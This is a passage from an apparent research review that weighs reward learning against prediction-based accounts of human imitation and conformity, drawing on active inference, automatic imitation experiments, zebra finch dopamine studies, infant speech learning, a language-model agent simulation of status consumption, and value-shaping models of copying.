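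Their best example is a study by Harris and colleagues of Hadza bow makers in Tanzania. The bows work well enough to provide most of the meat the Hadza eat. But expert makers did not know about some of the trade-offs in bow design, and most explained their choices with remarks like "it is the Hadza way". The makers seem to have learned what a bow maker does without working out why it works.

This is good evidence that skilled people don't always reason from consequences, but much weaker evidence against reward learning, which also doesn't require people to understand why something works. A rat can learn which lever to press by being rewarded with food, without being taught to calculate expected utility. Leibo and colleagues mainly argue against rational-choice theories in the social sciences. Deliberate calculation could well be a custom even if the dopamine system that learns from reward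 is not.

Leibo and colleagues' claim that their theory is simpler is also doubtful, because the network has to contain everything an adult knows about a culture, including what people in it enjoy. The theory takes that knowledge as given, so it is simpler partly because it starts after the knowledge is already in place.

### Moving by expecting to move

According to active inference, the newcomer extends a hand roughly as follows. The brain predicts the signals that the muscles and joints would send if the arm were moving forward. The arm is still hanging at the newcomer's side, so the actual signals don't match. The brain could remove this error by revising its prediction, as it does in perception, or it could keep the prediction and let reflexes move the arm until the signals match. To start the movement, the brain must briefly give little weight to the evidence that the arm isn't moving,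 or it would drop the prediction.

In predictive accounts, preferences are also expectations. A thirsty person expects to be in a body with enough water, and drinks until their sensations match that expectation. *The hierarchically mechanistic mind* extends this idea to social life, where the outcomes a person prefers are those that would not surprise them. A person's self-image can then work as a goal, so that someone who expects to be respectable acts in ways that keep that expectation true.

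In *Thinking through other minds*, Veissière, Constant and colleagues (2019) used active inference to explain how people acquire culture. They argue that people learn shared habits by taking part in practices that direct their attention, and that humans mainly use other people's expectations to predict and organise behaviour. People's surroundings also guide them. In *Regimes of Expectations*, Constant, Ramstead and colleagues (2019) use the example of a driver at a traffic light, who relies on remembered rules but also on the light, the other cars and the pedestrians. A newcomer at a reception can similarly rely on the queue and the host's posture.

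The article on culture drew 29 published commentaries. One called for a probabilistic theory of culture without the general principle of brain function behind active inference. Another proposed learning from other people's emotions as a quick complement to the article's account. In *TTOM in action* (2020), Veissière, Constant and colleagues replied that they were exploring how to add affective valence (whether something feels good or bad). This matters because reward theorists think good and bad feelings are the reason people copy anything. They also discussed how to develop empirical tests, without which the account mainly describes cultural learning in one vocabulary.

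### The pressure to do what others expect

People often feel that they should do what others expect even when their reputation isn't at stake. In *The sense of should*, Theriault, Young and Barrett (2021) try to derive this feeling from three premises: the brain makes predictions, prediction errors use energy, and the brain acts in advance to avoid that energy use.

If the newcomer bows like the guests ahead, the host responds as usual. If the newcomer salutes instead, the host doesn't know how to respond, the next guest hesitates, and the newcomer can no longer predict what anyone will do. Meeting other people's expectations keeps their behaviour predictable, which saves the newcomer energy. Theriault and colleagues accept that people also conform because they want to be well regarded, but they think the pressure to keep others predictable can make people conform even without that wish.

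Their account therefore predicts, unlike Byrnes's Approval Reward, that a boy whose classmates expect him to play the fool will feel some pressure to do it even if they think less of him each time. This is hard to test because unpredictable people may also punish or exclude someone. An experimenter would have to show that the pressure remains when the reactions are surprising but harmless.

Theriault-Brown's *Our brains use morality to save energy* applies the idea to moral feelings in general, including those that lead people to die for a cause. At most, saving energy explains why people feel obligated at all and why that feeling can sometimes override survival, since it can't benefit the person who dies.

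Tummolini and Pezzulo (2021), in *The epistemic value of conformity*, think that a motive to conform in order to keep others predictable could help order arise without anyone planning it, but they also call this motive intrinsically fragile. It might be fragile because people who conform only for this reason should stop once they can predict how others will react to a breach. Someone who has saluted at fifty receptions knows the confused silence that would follow if they didn't. The newcomer could also avoid nearly all social surprise by going home, so the theory needs some other reason for attending the reception.

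### Whom a predictor would copy

If people do whatever they predict, they must somehow ignore most of the behaviour they see. To explain how, theorists of prediction can appeal to identity, attention and inference about tastes.

Leibo and colleagues' theory relies mainly on identity. A trainee surgeon who sees herself as the same sort of person as a senior surgeon will use the senior surgeon's conduct to predict her own, whether or not she takes pleasure in the resemblance. Deferring to prestigious elders may also be one of the things beginners in a culture do. Prestige bias could then be a learned norm, and it could vary between cultures and trades.

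Attention affects which examples a learner can draw on. After nine bows, the newcomer may give a bow from another ordinary guest a probability of 0.95. By the earlier measure, the expected loss from watching that guest is only about 0.20. If the newcomer has no idea what the admired guest will do, the expected loss is 0.69, so there may be more to learn from watching him. A tossed coin is also unpredictable, but watching it teaches nothing about the next toss. In active inference, the value of an observation therefore depends on how much it should change the person's beliefs about something hidden, such as the rule for greetings. *Decision-Making in Repeated Games* (2025) makes the related point that people sometimes accept risks and costs to find out what others intend, which suggests that reducing this uncertainty has a value of its own. However, paying attention to someone is different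 from imitating them.

People can also learn whose choices predict what they themselves would like. Suppose a newcomer to a canteen has to choose between a soup and a stew, both unfamiliar, and initially gives each a probability of 0.5 of being the one they would prefer. Anna, whose preferences between pairs of dishes have matched the newcomer's nine times out of ten, takes the soup, so the newcomer should now give the soup a probability of 0.9. Ben takes the stew, but his preferences have matched only two times out of ten, so his choice is further evidence for the soup. Anna's choice favours the soup by 9 to 1 and Ben's by 4 to 1. If their choices are independent given the newcomer's preference, the combined odds are 9 × 4 = 36 to 1, a probability of about 97%.

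The newcomer has copied Anna and avoided Ben's choice without admiring her or disliking him. If the newcomer learns that Ben took the stew only because he is allergic to the soup, they can immediately disregard his choice. A learner who only adjusts stored weights after each meal would take longer. This kind of inference predicts which dish the newcomer will like, but it leads to a choice only because the newcomer wants a dish they like. So it can replace a special reward for copying, but it still depends on the ordinary reward of eating something they like.

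### Fifty simulated people on first dates

Leibo and several colleagues used simulations to test whether copying by pattern completion could turn objects into status symbols. *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling* (Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation with 50 agents, each a language model playing a person from Los Angeles with a life history and some money. Before acting, each agent answered the three questions about the situation, itself and what a person like it would do.

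The simulation lasted five days. Each day the agents traded food, gadgets, clothes and accessories in five rounds, then went through some everyday events. In the evening they went on first dates. Each agent read a description of one thing its partner was wearing, such as a Rolex watch, and the two talked for 80 turns. The conversation went into their memories before the next day's trading. In the control condition the agents only traded. The researchers ran each condition ten times and measured how much of the buying and bidding was for expensive status goods.

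| Condition | Status goods as a share of purchases | Status goods as a share of bids |
|---|---|---|
| Real brands, no dates | 21% | 12% |
| Real brands, dates | 35% | 31% |
| Real brands, dates, prices fixed | 48% | 45% |
| Invented brands, no dates | 18% | 19% |
| Invented brands, dates | 29% | 33% |

Another control group had everyday events but no dates, and behaved much like the agents who only traded, so the dates seem to have caused the difference. The invented brands show that the agents weren't just repeating what they had learned about Rolex and Chanel. They could still have recognised an expensive watch as a luxury from its description, so the experiment doesn't show that they built the idea of a status symbol from nothing.

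Demand for one collectible doll rose by about 1.45% for each 1% increase in its price. To find out whether high prices were attracting buyers, Cross and colleagues stopped prices from rising above their starting level. Status purchases increased. They conclude that social exposure drives demand, which then raises prices. The test rules out rising prices as the cause, but a Chanel handbag is expensive even at its starting price, so the agents could still have seen it as a sign of wealth.

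On the sixth day of another simulation, Cross and colleagues added influencers who called mainstream luxury goods inauthentic and praised new items. Demand rose for things like vintage film cameras when the influencers preferred a hipster style, and for designer trainers when they preferred streetwear. Demand for the hipster goods stayed flat in the streetwear group. So the agents' tastes followed what their particular influencers praised. The Chanel bag kept much of its value in both groups, which the researchers attribute to the agents' older memories of it.

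The effect extended beyond shopping. With dates, the agents shared political outrage in 42% of their choices, up from 29%, and chose a large public donation over a small anonymous one or none in 35%, up from 26%. Agents playing people from Kerala in India already chose green for a social media banner more than 70% of the time, and social contact strengthened that preference.

These agents had no numerical reward to maximise while they were shopping, so pattern completion can produce fashions without one. It is less clear that people produce fashions the same way, because the agents were built to do what a person like them would do, using a model that had learned from text by people who enjoy compliments and want to impress their dates. If human fashions depend on a reward for approval, a good imitator of human text could reproduce the fashions without having the reward. Dates were also assigned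 without regard to status, so most of the results concern exposure to other people and provide little evidence about why some people are copied more than others.

### Predicting what one will not do

People can predict a lot of behaviour that they have no tendency to perform. A waiter knows that the customers will sit down and eat, and a goalkeeper knows where a striker likes to shoot. Leibo and colleagues can easily explain these cases. The waiter isn't in the customer's role, so his network produces a waiter's behaviour.

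Predictive learning has a harder time explaining people who predict their own behaviour and then do something else. Someone who has failed to give up smoking six times may expect to fail again, and still put the cigarette out. A student who has never spoken in a seminar may predict another silent hour and then force herself to speak. Prisoners with strong psychopathic traits can often tell which acts are wrong and how people are supposed to behave, but this knowledge did not stop them from committing crimes.

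Leibo and colleagues can reply that several patterns compete. The smoker may also know what people who are determined to quit do, and a prisoner may see himself as someone who doesn't follow rules. The network also samples its actions, so unlikely ones will occasionally occur. But if a smoker who lights up was acting as a smoker and one who doesn't was acting as a quitter, identity could explain either result. To test this explanation, a researcher would have to measure beforehand how strongly people identify with each group, then show that identity predicts what they do better than how much they want each outcome.

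Active inference offers a different answer by separating forecasts from expectations that guide action. The smoker's forecast of failure is a belief that should change with the evidence. His expectation of being a non-smoker can stay fixed while he changes his behaviour to match it. This explains how a person can act against a forecast. However, an expectation that guides action behaves very much like a desire, and the theory must then explain why the smoker has this expectation when all his experience contradicts it.

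### Whether an expectation can be a reward

Critics suspect that active inference has renamed reward, and the mathematics gives them some support. In a common version, a person chooses between plans by giving each a score:

score = expected value of ln P(outcome) + expected information gain

P(outcome) is the probability that the person's preferences assign to an outcome, which can differ from how likely they think it is. Suppose the newcomer's preferences give the host's smile a probability of 0.9 and a wince 0.1. The logarithms are −0.11 and −2.30. If a bow produces a smile 80% of the time and a handshake 50% of the time, and neither teaches the newcomer anything, the bow scores −0.54 and the handshake −1.20, so the newcomer should bow.

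A reward theorist who makes a smile worth 2.2 more than a wince gets the same difference between the two greetings, 0.66. In general, anyone can convert preferred probabilities into rewards by taking logarithms, and convert them back by reversing the step. If the two descriptions differed only in this way, no choice between a bow and a handshake could show which is right.

Theorists of active inference can point to the second term, which makes people seek information even when no preferred outcome follows directly. The simple reward rule has no such term. But reinforcement learning researchers can add a curiosity bonus, and Constant and colleagues themselves describe active inference as akin to traditional reinforcement learning. Leibo and colleagues have a different defence, which is that their agents have no table of preferred outcomes. Instead, a memory such as "Alice likes to eat apples"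 changes which action is likely.

Where an expectation comes from matters more than the notation. A person who goes without food for a week does not come to prefer hunger because it has become normal. The expectation of being fed therefore can't simply be a record of what has happened, and it functions as an innate reward whatever it is called. The same is true if people "expect" approval from birth and keep seeking it after years of being ignored. Cross and colleagues come close to this kind of explanation when they write that their agents bought status goods "to gain social approval".

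By contrast, watching people bow is enough to create the expectation that people like oneself bow. If that expectation can also make someone bow, without any liking for bows, approval or fitting in, then prediction explains something that reward does not. A clear example would be a custom that people take up after merely seeing it often, even though it has never led to anything good for them or for anyone they watched. Theriault and colleagues' account doesn't provide one, because a use of energy that the brain learns to avoid is hard to distinguish from a punishment.

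### What the newcomer expects to do

On Leibo and colleagues' theory, the newcomer's greeting depends on who they take themselves to be. A simple way to write this is

P(bow) = P(ordinary guest) × P(bow, if ordinary) + P(honoured guest) × P(bow, if honoured)

Suppose the newcomer is 80% inclined to see themselves as an ordinary guest and 20% as an honoured guest, and thinks that ordinary guests bow 95% of the time and honoured guests 10% of the time. The chance that the newcomer bows is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78. If someone at the door introduces the newcomer as the guest of honour, the 80% might fall to 30%, which lowers the chance of a bow to about 36%. The calculation doesn't include the newcomer's feelings about the admired guest.

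News that the admired guest swindled his own brother should therefore have little effect on someone who already felt like an ordinary guest. It should affect a newcomer who had begun to identify with him and stops because of the news. A newcomer following active inference might also let someone else go first to gather more evidence about the rule. If the host holds out a hand before the newcomer has done anything, Theriault and colleagues would predict that the newcomer will shake it, whatever the previous nine guests did, because the host now expects a handshake.

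Prediction and reward learning would differ most clearly if nobody at this reception or any later one reacted differently to the two greetings. A reward learner's preference for bowing should then gradually fade, while a newcomer who completes patterns should become more likely to bow each time, because every bow they see or make is another precedent.

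## Whether watching others is enough to produce copying

A newcomer who watches nine guests bow sees only how bowing looks from the outside. To bow, the newcomer has to tighten and relax the right muscles, which no guest has shown them how to do. Byrnes thinks this gap stops observation from turning directly into behaviour, and that every act of imitation must therefore be motivated by a reward. Leibo and colleagues' theory requires observation to turn directly into behaviour, because it holds that people do what they predict someone like them would do.

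### Byrnes's argument in five steps

Byrnes makes the argument briefly in *Foom & Doom 2*. It has five steps:

1. When people learn by watching, their brains predict upcoming sights and sounds.
2. When people act, their brains send commands to muscles.
3. There is no straightforward way to translate such a prediction into such a command.
4. So people who imitate do it because they want to, whether or not they are aware of wanting to.
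5. What people want always comes, in the end, from reward signals.

Byrnes concludes that all human imitation depends on reward. Step 3 does not apply to a language model, because the letters it observes in training and the letters it later produces are the same kind of thing. To illustrate the step in people, he cites an example by Owain Evans and Jacob Steinhardt, who show a frame from a film and ask which actions are being performed. The frame shows where the bodies are, but not the commands that moved them there. In support of step 4, Byrnes points out that people don't imitate everyone.

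The first two steps are hard to dispute. Step 3 could mean that brains do not automatically get a translation from sights to movements, or that they can use one only when they want to copy. Only the second reading, which is stronger, leads to step 4. If people can learn without reward which of their own movements match which sights, watching someone could start a movement before the watcher wants to copy it.

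### How people match a movement they cannot see

Psychologists have worked on the gap in step 3, which they call the correspondence problem, for nearly a century. It is severe for frowns, because people can't see their own faces, but mild for hand gestures. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) also lists bowing as a hard case, because a bow looks quite different to the person making it than to someone watching.

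Heyes (2016) argues in *Homo imitans?* that children learn to match the sight of an action to the movement that produces it when they both see and do the same action. When a baby opens her mouth and her father copies her, the sight of an open mouth becomes linked to the command that opens her own. Mirrors and games in which everyone moves together provide similar experience. A sound can also create the link, if the baby hears the same pop when she opens her mouth and when her father opens his.

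A link between doing an action and seeing it forms only if doing it makes seeing it more likely. Suppose that during face-to-face play a father opens his mouth within a second of 60% of his baby's mouth openings, but only 10% of the time otherwise. Her movement raises the chance of seeing an open mouth by 50 percentage points, so a link should form. Heyes argues that opening her mouth when no face is in view need not weaken the link, because learning depends on context and the link becomes specific to times when a face is present.

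In Heyes's account, a baby's brain learns to link the sight of a mouth opening with the movement of opening her own by tracking which events go together. Nobody has to reward her for opening her mouth, and the process resembles predictive learning more than reward learning.

Experiments with adults support the idea that people learn these links. The OECS entry describes people who trained themselves to move their little finger whenever they saw someone else's index finger move. Afterwards, the sight of a moving index finger activated the muscles of their own little finger more than those of their index finger. In a study by Cook and colleagues that Heyes describes, adults repeatedly tried to copy a facial expression. Those who could see their own attempts improved steadily, but the others didn't improve at all. This suggests people have no inner sense of how closely their face matches another.

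On this account, people can't copy a movement they have never made. Heyes thinks they copy new actions by putting familiar movements in a new order, and finds no convincing evidence that anyone can copy an entirely new movement. The newcomer has bent forward many times before, for example to tie a shoelace, so bowing should be easy, but an unfamiliar speech sound may take a lot of practice.

Imitation in newborn babies would be evidence of an inborn translation, since newborns have had little chance to learn one. Meltzoff and Moore reported such imitation in 1977, but a study that tested 100 newborns at four ages found no evidence of it. *Does Neonatal Imitation Exist?* (Davis, Redshaw and colleagues, 2021) combined 336 results from 26 articles and found a positive average effect (d = 0.68). However, the results varied widely, and none of the 13 differences in method the researchers examined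 explained why. According to the OECS entry, a few laboratories were more likely than the rest to report large effects, and positive findings were more likely to be published. So studies of newborns do little to decide between the theories.

### Automatic imitation

If watching a movement can activate the same movement in the observer, people should be faster to make the movement they are watching and slower to make a different one. Psychologists call this effect automatic imitation. According to ideomotor theory, it happens because people store actions together with the sights and feelings those actions produce, so seeing the same effects in someone else partly activates the action. Active inference starts from a similar idea, that a movement begins with an expected sensation.

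In *Little evidence for cultural differences in automatic imitation*, Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2026) measured automatic imitation in 4,447 people from 22 countries. Participants held down two keys with their index and middle fingers, then lifted the finger indicated by a number on the screen. When the number appeared, a hand on the screen also lifted one of its fingers, which participants had no reason to copy.

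People respond faster in this task when the hand lifts the same finger as they do, but part of this advantage comes from position rather than imitation. Movement on the left of the screen makes it easier to respond with the finger on the left. The researchers mirrored the hand in half of the trials to separate the two effects. A match in position sped people up by about 44 milliseconds, and a match in finger by about 6, which is about 1% of the average response time in the first experiment (a little over half a second).

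The small effect appeared in all 22 countries when the positions matched, and in most of them when they didn't. Genschow and colleagues had expected it to be stronger in countries where people think of themselves more as members of a group, but they found no convincing evidence of this and only weak evidence against it. Still, a wish to fit in would be a surprising explanation for an effect that varied so little between such different societies.

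### From an urge to an action

These results count against Byrnes's claim that people always imitate because they want to. The participants wanted to follow the numbers, and copying the hand often made that harder. Byrnes could reply that imitation has brought rewards since infancy and that the effect is a leftover habit. But Heyes's account explains the effect without a history of rewards.

The results provide much less support for the idea that watching determines what people do. Participants gave the wrong response in only about 8% of trials, so the hand on the screen mostly changed how fast they moved rather than which finger they lifted. *Automatic Imitation* (Heyes, 2011) therefore describes the effect as a covert form of imitation. Similarly, the newcomer in the queue doesn't bow along with each of the nine guests. Seeing each bow may make bowing slightly easier, but something else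 must make the newcomer wait to bow until reaching the host.

In Heyes's account, whether people copy an action they see depends partly on the consequences they expect. Seeing the action creates an urge to perform it, and what they know about their situation can strengthen or suppress that urge. This would explain why quail tend to copy actions they have seen bring food. In one experiment that Heyes cites, the quail copied only those actions, so watching alone was not enough.

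People do act on some urges to copy. For example, adults often copy the gestures and facial expressions of people they are talking to without noticing. This is harder for Byrnes to explain than a delay of a few milliseconds, because the copying is visible and people don't report choosing it. He can say that the motive is unconscious, and there is a possible reward, since such mimicry tends to make people like and trust each other. But then he needs evidence for the motive besides the copying itself. It is also unclear how much of culture could spread this way, since a gesture copied during a conversation may not become a habit.

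### Copying useless steps

Children sometimes copy actions that don't help them reach their goal, such as waving a stick over a box before using it to open the box. According to the OECS entry, they do this more than other apes do. This might suggest that seeing an action is enough to make a child perform it.

The entry gives two other explanations and says researchers can't yet choose between them. Children may inherit a drive to copy, or they may copy because adults have rewarded them with approval for it. The first explanation resembles Byrnes's innate rewards, though a drive to copy differs from a drive for approval. The second is ordinary reward learning.

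Children might also assume that a step has a purpose they don't understand, which is often sensible. In many parts of Africa and South America, people cut, soak and dry cassava in a long sequence that removes cyanide, with little insight into why it works. Someone who left out the steps that looked useless could be poisoned. But this assumption can't easily explain why the five-year-olds removed a bolt from a transparent box, because they could see that the bolt did nothing.

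An experiment could separate these explanations by varying what children expect from others. If children copy for approval, they should drop the useless steps when they learn that adults around them disapprove of wasted effort. If they have an inborn drive to copy, or if they complete patterns as Leibo and colleagues propose, they should keep copying the steps for longer. Pattern completion also predicts that children will copy a step more often the more people they have seen perform it. Testing this needs care because a child may also infer that a step is useful from seeing many people perform it.

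### Object permanence in babies and chicks

A reader of *Foom & Doom 2* offered a different counterexample to Byrnes's claim about reward. The reader suggested that babies absorb object permanence (the idea that things continue to exist when out of sight) between about 8 and 12 months from adults who treat objects as permanent, and that no reward teaches it. People might acquire kindness the same way, as a default assumption of their culture.

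Byrnes asked what evidence could show that culture teaches object permanence, since no culture treats objects as impermanent. He also cited *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (Wood, Ullman and colleagues, 2024), a study of chicks that had never met another animal or been in a situation where object permanence led to good predictions. The researchers hatched the chicks in darkness and raised them in chambers with virtual scenery. Newly hatched chicks become attached to the first moving object they see, so the researchers could test where the chicks looked for that object after it disappeared.

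In the first experiment, eight chicks spent four days with a virtual object that never went behind anything. Then two screens rose, and the object moved behind one of them. During the next minute, all eight chicks spent more time near the correct screen. On harder trials, a screen covered the object and carried it to one side, and seven of the eight still favoured the correct screen.

In the second experiment, the object repeatedly disappeared behind one of two screens. For four chicks, it always came back from behind the same screen, and for another four, it always came back from behind the other one, as if it had teleported. The teleporting was predictable, and these chicks saw it thousands of times. Yet when the researchers tested them with screens that never came down, all four still waited where the object had vanished.

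Byrnes's description of the study is accurate but incomplete. The chicks had seen the object move smoothly when it was in view, and earlier work found that chicks raised with objects that visibly jump develop impaired object permanence, so some experience matters. The key result also comes from only four chicks, and human babies are much less mature at birth than newly hatched chicks. Wood and colleagues suggest that waves of retinal activity before birth might prepare the brain to expect continuous objects.

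The study is good evidence that an animal can have object permanence without learning it from culture, but it provides no evidence that reward teaches it. If anything, it shows that some expectations persist despite both kinds of learning, since thousands of consistent observations did not change where the chicks waited.

Object permanence is also a poor test of Byrnes's argument because it is a belief, not an action. A chick that knows where the object is will go there only if it wants to be near it. Byrnes similarly replied that his claim was about why people imitate, not how they learn facts. He added that kindness can't be a default assumption, since people in every culture know they could be unkind. The reader largely conceded, but asked whether early imitation might shape people's social drives, which can't be settled with the evidence from chicks.

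### How a zebra finch memorises a song

Young male zebra finches learn to sing in two stages, which lets researchers study observation and practice separately. A juvenile usually memorises the song of an adult tutor, often his father, by about 35 days of age. He then practises until the song settles into its adult form at about 90 days.

Hearing the song is not always enough for the first stage. Tanaka, Sun and colleagues (2018) note in *A mesocortical dopamine circuit enables the cultural transmission of vocal behavior* that juveniles readily copy tutors they interact with, but not songs they hear passively through a speaker. They found that a singing tutor excited midbrain cells in the juvenile that release dopamine in a brain area involved in song. The review *Fluorescent Biosensors for Neurotransmission and Neuromodulation* adds that a recording of the bird's own recent tutor did not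 have this effect. When the researchers artificially stimulated this pathway while playing a song through a speaker, the juveniles learned the song. Drugs that block dopamine reduced the effect.

The difference between live tutors and recordings is smaller in other work. *A memory-driven auditory program ensures selective and precise vocal imitation in zebra finches* reports average similarity scores of 65.2 for birds that had a live tutor throughout or met the same tutor again, and 48.4 for birds that heard recordings. Birds whose live tutoring began only after 45 days scored 51.7, hardly better than birds that heard recordings. Juveniles that approached the tutor more often to listen also copied him better, and a drug that raises dopamine made juveniles approach more often.

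Dopamine does not always act as a reward signal, so its release during tutoring does not show that the juvenile finds his tutor's song rewarding. He may only listen during tutoring, which leaves no singing of his own to reinforce. The dopamine could instead mark the song as worth remembering. In that case, the first stage is predictive learning that turns on for live singers. If the dopamine also makes the juvenile seek out his tutor, it both rewards him and helps him remember the song.

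### How the finch learns to sing what he remembers

A finch that has memorised a song must still practise before it can sing it. In *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025) studied how six young males learned through this practice. The birds lived with their parents for about 47 days and then alone, so no tutor could approve of their singing. From day 61 to day 100, the researchers recorded their songs and measured dopamine in Area X, a part of the brain that helps control singing.

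The songs contained 25 different syllables. Each time a bird sang one, the researchers measured how close it was to the version he would sing as an adult, and compared this with his previous 11 attempts. Suppose an attempt is 8 units from the adult version. If the previous attempts averaged 10 units, it is an improvement, and dopamine should rise. If they averaged 6, it is a setback, and dopamine should fall.

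Dopamine followed this pattern. It rose after the best tenth of attempts for 24 of the 25 syllables and fell after the worst tenth for all 25, usually about a quarter of a second after the syllable began. Over the next few hundred attempts, the syllables tended to move towards the versions that had come with more dopamine.

These signals can be positive or negative, so they resemble errors in predicting reward more than errors in predicting what the bird would hear. A prediction theorist can still argue that the memorised song acts as an expectation and that practice reduces the mismatch between it and the bird's own song, but the bird also has to find out which muscle commands reduce that mismatch. He seems to do this by trial and error, with dopamine signalling which attempts were better.

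Kasdin and colleagues judged each attempt against the bird's own later song, not his tutor's, so their results could also arise if dopamine reinforced syllables for reasons unrelated to the tutor. The song would still drift towards whatever dopamine reinforced, and those attempts would look good in hindsight. The researchers partly address this by showing that when a bird was adding a sound from his tutor's syllable to his own, the attempts that contained the sound came with more dopamine.

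The study also recorded dopamine without changing it, but earlier experiments manipulated it in adult finches. When researchers activated dopamine fibres each time a bird sang a syllable at a high pitch, the bird began to sing it higher. Duke Today's *A Hit of Dopamine Tells Baby Birds When Their Song Practice Is Paying Off* (2025) reports that a second team, at Duke University, recorded young finches practising alone in soundproof rooms and also found that skilful singing brought a burst of dopamine.

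The finch case supports step 3 of Byrnes's argument, at least for new movements. The bird learns the target song by listening, but he needs weeks of practice and something like a reward signal to reproduce it. He practises alone, so the reward does not come from admiration. *Correctness is its own reward* proposes that such learners build their own reward by comparing what they hear with what they are aiming for. A brain could therefore reward accurate copying without rewarding approval or fitting in.

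*A common neural circuit mechanism for internally guided and externally reinforced forms of motor learning* (Hisey, Kearney and Mooney, 2018) found that practice without outside rewards and learning from outside reinforcement use the same dopamine circuit. *Dopaminergic error signals retune to social feedback during courtship* (Roeser, Gadagkar and colleagues, 2023) found that when a male courts a female, these dopamine signals adjust to her responses.

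Birds may still need dopamine after they have learned their song. In the preprint *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, Xiao and Roberts (2026) suppressed dopamine signalling just as adult birds began to sing, and the birds' songs gradually and severely deteriorated. This fits Byrnes's view that learned behaviour needs continuing reward. But dopamine at the start of a song could also help the bird begin singing, so the result doesn't show that the song itself has to stay rewarding.

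### Babies learning to speak

Babies also need to learn which sounds their language uses and how to make them. In 2003, Patricia Kuhl and colleagues had nine-month-old American babies spend 12 sessions with Mandarin speakers. Afterwards, these babies distinguished Mandarin speech sounds better than babies who had heard only English. Babies who were given the same speakers and material through video or audio recordings showed no such learning.

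As with the finches, live company made the difference, but the experiment does not show why. Babies may enjoy live people, pay more attention to them, or learn more from someone who looks at objects while naming them. In later work from Kuhl's laboratory, published in 2018, babies learned more from Mandarin videos when another baby was with them. So a live speaker may not be essential if something else makes the situation social.

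In an experiment that Michael Goldstein and colleagues published in 2003, mothers of eight-month-olds smiled, moved closer and touched their babies on cue. Some did this immediately after the baby babbled, while others did it just as often but at times unrelated to the babbling. Only the babies who got immediate responses began to make more mature sounds. The smiles and touches contained no speech to copy, so imitation does not explain this result, but reward learning explains it well.

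In a later study, Goldstein and Schwade (2008) had mothers respond with speech. Babies whose mothers replied immediately began to use the sound patterns of those replies in their own babbling, but babies who heard speech at unrelated times did not, so hearing speech was not enough without the right timing. The babies who got immediate replies seem to have picked up the general pattern rather than the exact sounds, so they must have learned something about the structure of what they heard.

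A quick reply could work as a reward, but it could also show the baby which of its sounds got a response, or simply come when the baby is paying attention. Unlike the finch studies, these experiments did not measure or block reward signals. Like finches, babies can hear themselves and compare their sounds with what they remember. Someone learning to frown or bow needs a mirror to get similar feedback.

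### Learning how to act and deciding to act

The finches memorize a song by listening to it, and reward appears to guide the practice through which they learn to sing it. Something similar may happen when people move to a new region and gradually acquire its accent. They could learn how the locals sound by predicting their speech, but they still have to learn which tongue movements produce those sounds.

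The newcomer at the reception is in a different position because bending forward is a familiar movement and, by Heyes's account, already linked to the sight of a bow. The newcomer therefore doesn't need reward to learn how to bow, and the finch studies don't show that reward is needed to decide to bow. None of these experiments shows whether people ever adopt a familiar gesture permanently just because they have often seen it.

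Researchers could test whether watching is enough by showing people a neutral gesture many times, in a setting where nobody reacts to whether they use it, and checking whether they still use it weeks later. They would also have to vary who makes the gesture, because the finger-lifting task showed people only an anonymous hand. The small urge to imitate in that task therefore cannot explain why the newcomer would follow the admired guest over the other nine.

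## Whether following others is itself rewarding

A newcomer who knows how to bow still has to decide whether to do it, and other people's choices could influence that decision without making anything feel good. Psychologists have mostly studied this by having adults choose between abstract symbols for small sums of money. These tasks are very different from real manners, but they let researchers measure how much seeing one choice changes a person's later choices, and how long the effect lasts.

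### Three ways another person's choice can matter

Suppose the newcomer has no preference between bowing and shaking hands, and then sees the admired guest shake hands. Decision biasing would make the newcomer more likely to shake hands on the next choice only, while value shaping would make them value handshakes more. The newcomer could also infer what the guest wants or is trying to achieve, and use that as a guide.

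Najar, Bonnet and colleagues (2020), in *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*, turned all three into equations. The simplest version of decision biasing changes the probability P of choosing the option the learner has just seen someone choose:

P ← P + k(1 − P)

Value shaping changes its value V instead:

V ← V + k(1 − V)

In both, k is the strength of the other person's influence. The equation for value shaping is the ordinary rule for learning from reward, with the reward set to 1. The learner treats another person's choice as if it had produced a reward, so the researchers call this reward a pseudo-reward.

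Suppose both types of greeting start with a value of 0 and a probability of 50%, and k is 0.3. Under decision biasing, the chance of a handshake rises to 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 65% for the next greeting. It returns to 50% for the one after that, because the newcomer's stored values are still equal.

Under value shaping, the value of a handshake rises from 0 to 0.3. With the feature model's choice rule and β set to 0.5, the chance of a handshake is also about 65%. But it stays there until the newcomer's own experience or another sighting changes the value. If the guest shakes hands again, the value rises to 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.51.

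| | Next greeting | The greeting after that | After seeing a second handshake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision biasing | 65% | 50% | 65% |
| Value shaping | 65% | 65% | 73% |

An inference about the guest's goals can also last, but the newcomer stores it separately from their own values. If the newcomer learns that the guest shakes hands only because a bad back stops him from bowing, they can discard the inference at once. Value shaping leaves the newcomer with a value of 0.3 but no record of where it came from.

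### Copying that lasts

Najar and colleagues tested these possibilities on 24 adults and then on another 44. Players repeatedly chose between two symbols, one of which won points more often. Between their own choices they saw which symbol a partner had picked, but never whether the partner had won. The partner was really a computer program, which picked the better symbol either 80% or 20% of the time. The researchers used 20% rather than 50% so that the bad partner would be as consistent as the good one.

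Players sometimes made several choices in a row after seeing their partner choose, so the researchers could check whether the partner's influence faded. Decision biasing predicts that people will copy more on the first of these choices than on the second. Neither the standard decision-biasing model nor an improved version, which let the effects of several observations add up, could reproduce the players' behavior. Value shaping and goal inference both could, though goal inference fit the data slightly less well.

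When the researchers fitted the models to all the choices of players with a good partner, value shaping best described an estimated 90% of players in the first experiment and nearly all of them in the second. For players with a bad partner, a model that ignored the partner usually fitted best. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier study of 302 people, in which the payoffs drifted and the partners' choices were recordings of real players. Value shaping was again the best model overall, but it best described only about half the players.

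Players couldn't see whether the partner won, so they needed another way to judge the partner's skill. Najar and colleagues suggest that k rises when the partner picks the symbol the player already thinks is better, and falls when the partner picks the other one. Adding this rule improved the model's fit in the first two experiments. In the larger study, the partners differed less in skill, and people copied the better partner more only if the experimenters had told them how the partner scored on an intelligence test.

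When the researchers allowed k to be negative in a supplementary analysis, value shaping became the best model even for players with a bad partner in the second experiment. Some of these players may have come to value a symbol less because a bad player had picked it. They would then have been avoiding the choices of someone incompetent, rather than someone they disliked.

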